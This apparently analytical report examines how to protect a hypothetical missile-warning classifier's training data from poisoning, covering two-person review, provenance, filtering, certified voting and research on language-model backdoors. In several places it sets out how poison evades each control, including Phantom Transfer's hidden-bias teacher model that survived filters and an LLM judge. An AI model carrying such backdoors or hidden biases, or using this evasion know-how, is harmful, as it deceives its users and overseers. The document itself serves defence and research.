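Two people acting together can defeat two-person integrity. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of NIST's catalogue, says only that separating duties helps to reduce malicious activity "without collusion". Criminals can also force both people to cooperate, as they did with the key-holders in two robberies that Pedersen describes. At a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, they poured liquid accelerant over the two guards who could open the vault, after an employee had told them which guards to threaten. In Belfast in 2004, gangs held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage, and the officials let them take £26.5 million.

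In both cases the robbers knew in advance which two people they needed. Rotating dual-authorisation duties, as NIST advises, makes those people harder to predict, and drawing them at random makes it harder still. Suppose two of the developer's 50 analysts collude. If the proposer may choose the reviewer, all ten bad changes pass. If the tool draws one of the other 49 analysts for each change, and honest reviewers catch half of the bad changes, the chance that all ten pass is about 0.12%, compared with about 0.10% if there were no accomplice. The draw has to be final, or the proposer could withdraw and resubmit each change until the tool drew the accomplice.

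One person with two accounts can get around a two-person rule without an accomplice. Under the same catalogue entry, staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. In the warning example, an administrator who can create an analyst's account and edit the log could propose a change from one account, approve it from the other and then alter the log to hide it.

Reviewers probably approve bad changes out of habit more often than they conspire to. After months of sensible proposals, a reviewer starts to approve them without checking. Suppose that reviewers are so rushed in one month out of twenty that they approve everything, and that an attacker submits all ten bad changes in a single month. The chance that all ten pass rises from 0.1% to about 5%, almost entirely because of the rushed months.

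A study published in 2021 examined a similar rule at an Australian children's hospital, where two nurses had to check certain medicine doses. Researchers watched the nurses at work and found that they nearly always followed the rule but almost never checked independently. Usually the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. These checks did not clearly reduce errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Results from breast screening are more encouraging. Many European programmes have two specialists read each mammogram, and studies generally find that this detects more cancers than a single reader does. Neither setting involves saboteurs, so the results are better evidence about honest mistakes than about insiders.

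Strict controls have failed even for nuclear weapons. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. It took about 36 hours for anyone to notice that the warheads were missing. Air Force investigators found that several crews had skipped required checks. The rules were strict and the personnel had been screened, but everyone expected the missiles to be unarmed.

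Two diligent reviewers can also agree on a wrong label because they rely on the same faulty reference. If the developer's missile catalogue lists too short a burn time for one missile, both will rule out a genuine launch because it burned longer than the listed time. The best remedy is to give them different evidence. Breaking Defense notes that observing a target with several sensors, such as radar and infrared, can catch deceptions that would fool any one of them. The proposer could work from the heat signature and the reviewer from a radar track. The reviewer would then need clearance for the radar data, which further shrinks the pool of eligible people.

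Bulk scripts cause the largest gap between the number of approvals and the number of judgements. An engineer might write a script that relabels 3,000 events after a sensor fault, and a reviewer might approve it as one change. If 40 of those events are real launches and the reviewer examines a random 50, the sample will miss all 40 about half the time. The tool should therefore list every label that a script would alter and pull out any that belong to recorded launches for individual review. Reviewing the 40 launches in this example would take two hours. The tool should also count changes by record, so that this script appears in the monthly figures as 3,000 changes.

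### When contractors do the labelling

Military AI depends heavily on labelling bought from outside companies. Todd Myers, then automation lead at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Breaking Defense that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". In September 2024 the NGA announced plans for a data-labelling programme worth about $700 million. Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, such as the labelling company Scale AI, and call for research into how suppliers could credibly assure buyers that their data is sound.

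In the warning example, a contractor labels the 900,000 background events. If both the proposer and the reviewer work for that contractor, they share a manager, a set of instructions and perhaps a bonus for speed. A dishonest manager could direct both. For system authorisations, NIST describes a stronger form of joint approval in which at least one official comes from outside the organisation, for independence. The developer could likewise require a government analyst's signature on any change that moves a record into or out of the "launch" class. The contractor could still approve changes between kinds of background event, such as fires and gas flares.

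Two-person review of label changes does not check the contractor's first labels. Government analysts cannot repeat all 7,500 hours of labeling, but they can relabel a random sample. A sample of 9,000 events takes 75 hours and gives a good estimate of the contractor's ordinary error rate, but it would include, on average, only 0.4 of 40 hidden launches.

### Can a model be the second reviewer?

A model could review every label change in seconds, at any hour and without fatigue. It would not meet the official definitions, which refer to authorised or qualified individuals, and NIST's text makes those individuals accountable for the change. This obstacle is partly a matter of wording that agencies could revise, but the technical objections are harder to resolve.

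A person who catches half of the bad changes may do so roughly at random, but a model with the same catch rate is likely to be consistent, so it might catch every false label for one missile type and none for another. For an attacker targeting a single type, the chance that all 40 changes pass could be closer to 50% than to one in a trillion. The attacker might also learn which type to choose by submitting harmless proposals and watching the answers. Whoever maintains the model would also control the second signature on every label change.

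The warning classifier itself would be the worst choice to review label changes. If an earlier version learned from poisoned labels, it would approve more of them and reject corrections. A model from another supplier, trained on different data, avoids this problem. Banerjee and Aarne similarly suggest that government offices could buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work.

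In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, a language model acting as judge failed to filter out poisoned samples even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked and what the resulting behaviour looked like. Those samples were for training language models, though. A model may find a false label on a clear heat signature more easily, because the label contradicts something visible in the record. The result is more worrying for clean-label poisoning, where there is no such contradiction.

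A model is more useful for searching the labels that nobody has proposed to change. Suppose an independent model examines all 900,000 background events and flags the 1% that look most like launches. Two people could each review those 9,000 events at three minutes per event, which would take 900 hours in total, compared with 7,500 hours to recheck every event once. If they want to change a label, the tool should record that the model flagged the event and still require both people's signatures.

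## What the controls detect and what they miss

Of the six controls, only two-person approval requires anyone to look at a heat signature. The other five compare records with files, keys, rules or other records. Eight hypothetical corruptions of the warning dataset, each checked against all six controls, show how this difference affects detection. In each case, we assume that the developer has implemented everything well: an outside office holds the reference root, independent witnesses copy the log, every processing step writes its lineage entry, and the labelling tool draws second reviewers at random.

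### Eight cases

In the table, "reveals" means the control raises an alarm before anybody suspects the data. "Traces" means it raises no alarm but helps identify the cause or the affected models once somebody has found the problem another way. "Misses" means it does neither.

| Case | Hash | Signature | Log | Lineage | Bill of materials | Two-person approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a stored heat signature | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Traces | Reveals, if the buyer has the data | Misses |
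| One analyst relabels 40 launches | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Reveals some |
| Two analysts collude to relabel them | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Reveals some |
| The labelling contractor signs 40 false labels | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Misses |
| A simulation programmer distorts correctly labelled launches | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Misses |
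| A foreign state stages events for the satellite | Misses | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Misses |
| The simulator contains an error | Misses | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Misses |
| A borrowed pretrained model has a backdoor | Misses | Traces | Misses | Traces | Traces | Misses |

Alarms appear only in the first three rows. None of the 30 combinations of case and control in the last five rows raises an alarm.

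The controls work best against an intruder who alters a record. The altered record no longer matches the signed and witnessed root, so training stops before the software loads any data.

If a lone analyst enters 40 false labels, reviewers will probably reject at least one, and the log then lists everything else that analyst has changed. An accomplice among the reviewers helps little when the tool assigns reviewers at random.

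The labelling contractor's false labels arrive with the original delivery, so they never trigger a second review. The contractor's signature is valid because the contractor is authorized to label background events. But an analyst who opened one of the 40 records would see a launch labelled "not a launch".

Opening the files would not reveal the distorted simulations. If a programmer dimmed the first few seconds of every simulated launch of one missile, each record would still show a launch labeled "launch", and a careful reviewer would approve all of them.

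In the staging case, a foreign state burns fuel at a test site so that the fire brightens like the opening seconds of a launch. The satellite measures the fire correctly, the operator signs the file, and an analyst checks a radar track and correctly labels the event "not a launch". After enough of these events, the classifier may learn to dismiss that kind of brightening. Nobody in the developer's supply chain has made a mistake, so the signature identifies an operator who did nothing wrong. Lineage records can be used to list every event from the same site, but only if someone thinks to search for them.

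The simulator error involves no attacker. The contractor can sign, log and list simulated launches that have the wrong burn time without making a false entry. Lineage helps only after somebody notices the error, for example by comparing a simulation with a recorded launch.

When a developer uses someone else's model, a matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, and a signature shows who released it. A model with a backdoor can pass both checks. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) calls signed models "likely not enough", because some models are trained on the outputs of other models and so pass poison along. Inspecting the file is also of little help, since poisoned training data leaves no obvious fingerprints in the finished system, according to Banerjee and Aarne.

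### The argument behind the table

The pattern follows from four premises:

1. Each control checks records about data, such as a hash, a signature or a list of processing steps.
2. Checking a record can show that it disagrees with the data or with another record, or that it breaks a rule.
3. Records can be true and follow every rule while the data misleads the model that learns from it.
4. Poison that enters before the record begins, or with valid approval, leaves the records true and the rules unbroken.

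Checking records alone therefore cannot reveal such poison.

Two-person approval can reveal false labels because a reviewer judges the heat signature. The approval record proves only that two people signed, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking leaves the same kind of record.

The developer could write stricter rules, such as having the training software reject an event near a known launch site if the event has no radar track. This would probably catch some of the labelling contractor's 40 false labels. The rule works because a radar track is independent evidence about the event, so the developer has added a check on the data and used the record to enforce it.

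The second premise is the most open to challenge, because an accurate record can still show something odd. If 30 of this month's 200 new fires come from one valley in the same week, the lineage record shows the cluster, and an alert engineer may ask about it. But the cause could be a wildfire. The conclusion therefore has to be narrower than "provenance cannot help." Records can help engineers decide where to look for poisoned data that was approved, but somebody still has to examine the data.

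Some proposals make stronger claims for provenance records. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) presents VAMP, a system by three Microsoft researchers that extends a tool for authenticating news media to machine learning. The creator of a dataset signs a manifest that binds the dataset's description to hashes of the data and labels. Other manifests cover the training software, the finished model and the test set, and the training program checks the manifests before it starts. The paper describes the system's integrity as "assured" once hashes have authenticated the datasets, software and model.

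This is right in the narrow sense of integrity, provided that the manifest service, its tools and the certificate authorities are secure, as Stokes and colleagues assume. But their scheme authenticates whatever the dataset's creator puts in. The labelling contractor would count as a creator, so VAMP would authenticate the 40 false labels. They fairly object that the alternative, statistical detection of poison, produces both false alarms and misses. A hash comparison almost never does either, but it shows only whether the data has changed since it was hashed.

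### Testing data source by source

Provenance can also help indirectly, for example through deterrence, which may work on analysts and on contractors with future sales to lose. Deterrence does little against a thief using someone else's key, and nothing against a foreign state that stages events, because that state never signs anything.

The more useful contribution is that provenance lets the developer sort records by origin and test each group's effect on the model. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a filter. They called it the first defence to use provenance for removing poison before training, when others used it only to investigate afterwards. It works as follows:

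1. Set aside some records that somebody has verified.
2. Divide the remaining records by a provenance feature, such as the device that produced them, its firmware version or the user account.
3. Train one model with a group and one without it.
4. Compare the two on the verified records. If the model without the group does better, discard the group.
5. Repeat for every group.

An older method tested records one at a time. Grouping records makes the damage easier to see, because one bad record hardly changes a model while a hundred may. It also saves work, since the warning developer could test 50 analysts with about 50 retrainings, compared with a million for individual records.

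Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on simulated networks of devices, some of which sent only poisoned records. The models were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and chose between two classes, so 50% accuracy is no better than random guessing. The table gives the average accuracy in four of their settings.

| Records per device | Devices compromised | Clean data only | No defence | Record-by-record filter | Source-by-source filter |
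|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90.5% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| 70 | 20% | 93.0% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% |

The filter recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the settings. In the second row it did worse than no defence because it threw out honest devices, and each mistake removed 50 good records. With 100 records per device, it stopped helping once attackers controlled half of the devices. In an experiment with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, the filter needed at least 120 verified records to improve on no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection.

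Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for developers with no verified data, which they left for fuller testing later. The developer splits every source's records at random between training and evaluation, then removes the suspect source from both halves. In their small demonstration, removing poison only from the training half lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because wrong answers still matched the poisoned evaluation records. Removing it from both halves raised accuracy to 93%. The developer needs provenance to identify which evaluation records came from the suspect source.

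The developer of the warning classifier would have to score each missile type separately. With only four verified launches of one type, one lucky answer changes the score by 25 percentage points. The groups of training data removed also have to be small enough that the classifier can work without them. Removing the simulation contractor's whole delivery would take away 98,000 of the 100,000 launches and would probably make the classifier worse even if the simulations were poisoned. Grouping by batch, simulator version or programmer would work better, unless the corruption affects every group.

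A backdoor defeats the comparison entirely. The verified records don't contain the trigger, so both models score the same.

Later methods, such as poison forensics, rely less on provenance. The same IBM group worked on activation clustering, which sorts records by a neural network's internal responses to them.

### How well content checks fill the gap

Most methods for cleaning training data assume that poisoned records look different from ordinary ones. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Adding more poisoned records therefore makes an attack stronger but easier to detect. An attacker who needs only a few dozen records can avoid most of this trade-off.

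A common check compares each label with the labels of similar records. If an analyst has mislabelled five launches of a missile and 35 others are labelled correctly, the five stand out. If all 40 are wrong, their nearest neighbours share the false label, so the check misses the error unless it also compares the records with good simulations of the same missile. Vassilev and colleagues also report an impossibility result for defences against attacks on whole subpopulations, and the launches of one missile form a natural subpopulation.

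Research cited by Vassilev and colleagues found that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, a brief double dip in brightness might always appear with the label "not a launch" in the warning dataset. The pattern might come from a kind of industrial flare, or somebody might have planted it. Software that has only the records has no basis for deciding which, but an engineer can draw on knowledge from outside the dataset about how flares burn.

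Every practical detector makes an assumption. One method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data and searches for the records that support it. Methods that reconstruct the trigger generally assume that it sits in a fixed place. Another approach trains a second model to recognise backdoored models, which requires thousands of example models. This would be infeasible for a large language model but might be feasible for a small warning classifier.

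Most of these defences were built for image classifiers with fixed triggers and may not work well elsewhere. Severi and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, found that two established methods, including activation clustering, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Infrared events differ from both of these cases, so the developer would have to plant test poison in a copy of the warning dataset to learn what any detector catches there.

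Because integrity attestation comes after cleaning in NIST's taxonomy, the signed root also covers everything the filter missed. The developer should keep the uncleaned records too, and record the filter's version in the lineage graph, so that it can run a better filter on the same data later. Hershkovitz is pessimistic about each layer of defence on its own, because screening struggles with poison designed to look valid, and audits of finished models are expensive and may miss small, well-placed distortions.

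### What language-model experiments add

Much of the newest evidence comes from language models, which differ from the warning classifier in size, training and output, so some of the findings apply to it better than others.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor, but slowly.

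The figure of 250 applies to one kind of trigger in text generators, so it should not be read as a threshold for sensor classifiers. A classifier with two answers might need more poisoned records or fewer. More generally, a low percentage of poisoned records does not make a dataset safe. If the warning dataset contained 250 poisoned records, a random sample of 10,000 would include two or three on average, which the auditor would still have to recognise, and there would be an 8% chance that it included none.

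For some attacks, the percentage of poisoned data does matter. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a "teacher" model that answered ordinary requests briefly while under hidden instructions to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. Even after the researchers deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target, other models trained on the rest picked up the preference, though to very different degrees. After training on the Reagan data, one model named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers and another in 6%. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share of poison was decisive here. This differs from Souly's result, plausibly because Souly's trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so clean text does little to contradict it, whereas the main Phantom Transfer attack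 has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts the poison.

The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one that paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained on known samples of the poison sorted answers into clean and four kinds of poisoned with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected a problem, but did worse when a password triggered the behaviour. Draganov and colleagues conclude that defenders need to combine provenance with audits of whole datasets and of trained models.

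This result applies only partly to the warning example. The poison worked much better in answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, than in more constrained answers. A label with two possible values can carry almost no hidden signal, but a heat signature produced by a generative model can carry more, so the result is a reason for caution about AI-generated launch data. The warning developer also has an advantage over anyone filtering text, because a radar track or a launch announcement can show that a label is false. No comparable outside evidence exists for a politely worded answer with a hidden bias.

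Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective in a small image classifier. They took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each, and labelled them all "7". They added 2,000 correctly labelled digits from the classes 5, 6, 8 and 9, and continued training a network that could already read digits. When they put the patch on test digits from those four classes, which they had never poisoned, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the network called at most 0.3% of the test digits a 7.

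Their explanation is that the patch appears only on digits from 0 to 4 in the poisoned records, so a network trained on those records alone can attribute the label "7" to the digit's shape instead of the patch. Clean digits of the same shapes rule that out, so the network learns to rely on the patch. Adding the same number of clean digits from the other four classes lowered the figure to 6.2%, which suggests that the contrast, not the extra volume, causes the effect. The language-model experiments followed the same pattern. In one, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned number lists never answered in German, but after the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, it did so in 72% of replies to prompts containing the trigger name.

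This undermines two practices. A developer might train a test classifier only on a new batch of simulated launches, see nothing strange, and approve the batch. The backdoor could still appear once the batch joins the 900,000 background events. Source-by-source filtering is better in this respect because it compares models trained on the full mixture, although it still needs test records that contain the trigger. The other practice, which the NSA and its partners recommend, is adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. That should help against plain mislabelling, but clean records that resemble the poisoned ones and lack the trigger may strengthen a backdoor.

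Clarke and colleagues tested a simple network and two small language models, using poisoned data they built themselves. They suggest removing source-identifying features before mixing data, but they did not test this. The warning developer could, for example, round every supplier's brightness values in the same way. A quirk in a supplier's files is dangerous mainly if an attacker can reproduce it in what the satellite sees, which is much harder with a rounding pattern than with a flicker.

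### Voting among separately trained models

Certified defences limit how much damage a given number of bad records can do, whatever the records look like, so unlike detectors they don't have to recognise poisoned data. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* argues that a method with a guarantee may be preferable to one that seems to work better but has none.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed function of each record alone assigns it to a part, so adding or removing one record doesn't move any others and changes only one part, one model and at most one vote.

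Suppose that the warning developer trains 50 models and that, for a certain event, 35 vote "launch" and 15 vote "not a launch". Each vote that an attacker turns narrows the gap of 20 by two. After nine changes the vote is 26 to 24, and "launch" still wins. After ten it is 25 to 25. The method breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the answer survives ten changes if "launch" has the lower number and nine if it doesn't. In symbols, if *n* models vote for the winner and *m* for the runner-up, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

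ρ = ⌊(*n* − *m* − *t*) / 2⌋

where *t* is 0 if the winner has the lower class number and 1 if it does not, and the brackets mean rounding down. The developer should give "launch" the lower number, so that a tie raises an alarm. The calculation works even if the data already contains poison, because it shows that the clean dataset would have given the same answer, provided that it differs by no more than ρ records.

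Altering a record counts as deleting one and inserting another, so the same vote protects against only four or five altered or relabelled records. Levine and Feizi's second version, for false labels, assigns each record to a part without looking at its label, so a false label affects only one model. Each model learns from all the records without their labels, plus the labels in its own part.

This protection varies by task. For at least half of the test images, the model's prediction was provably safe against more than 500 insertions or deletions on handwritten digits, 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The version for false labels tolerated over 600 of them on the digits, 176 on the traffic signs and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

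Forty relabelled launches are more than the 50 models in the example can tolerate. With 1,000 models and a vote of 700 to 300, the limit would be about 100 altered records, which is enough to cover the forty. But each model would then learn from about 1,000 records, including two real launches. At most 40 of the models would train on a real launch of the rare missile, so the rest would depend on simulations. If those are poor, the models may vote for the wrong answer by a wide margin, and the guarantee would protect that answer too.

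The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), assuming the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by reusing each record in several models in a controlled way. There may be little room for further improvement. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn efficiently from little data.

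The NSA and its partners also recommend combining several models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. They don't mention that the models need separate training data. Fifty models trained on the same million records would all learn from the same 40 false labels.

Voting offers weak protection against a supplier, because the supplier's bad records can reach every part. Signed provenance could help by letting the developer assign whole batches to parts, so that one bad batch of 5,000 simulated launches would corrupt one model instead of all 50. But the 98,000 simulated launches make only about 20 such batches, so at least 30 models would have to learn what a launch looks like from real launches alone. An error in the simulator would still reach every model trained on simulated launches.

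### Does an abrupt change mean an attack?

The May 2025 guidance attributes slow changes in a classifier's performance to drift and treats abrupt ones as a probable attack, but its own list of causes of drift includes abrupt ones, such as a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. A satellite software update that changed the brightness scale would also abruptly disrupt the warning classifier. Non-malicious changes of this kind are probably much more common than attacks. If the developer sees 20 of them and one abrupt attack in ten years, 20 of the 21 abrupt changes are non-malicious.

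Slow change doesn't rule out an attack either. An attacker who supplies slightly distorted records for every monthly retraining can shift the classifier a little at a time, much as in the attacks on industrial detectors.

Poisoned training data can only affect the classifier when somebody retrains it. Between retrainings the parameters stay fixed, so a change in performance must come from the inputs or from tampering with the model. At a retraining, honest errors and poison both tend to appear as a sudden step. The developer can learn more from three comparisons than from the speed of the change:

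1. Compare the hash of the model in use with the approved one. A mismatch means that somebody has replaced or altered it.
2. Run the previous version on the same recent events. If it has declined just as much, the inputs have probably changed.
3. If only the new version does worse, look at the retraining. The lineage graph lists the records, labels and code that differ between the two versions.

These comparisons locate the cause, but they don't establish whether anyone intended it. They also require enough events to compare. If the missile flies twice a year, the developer gets too few results to tell whether a change is slow or abrupt.
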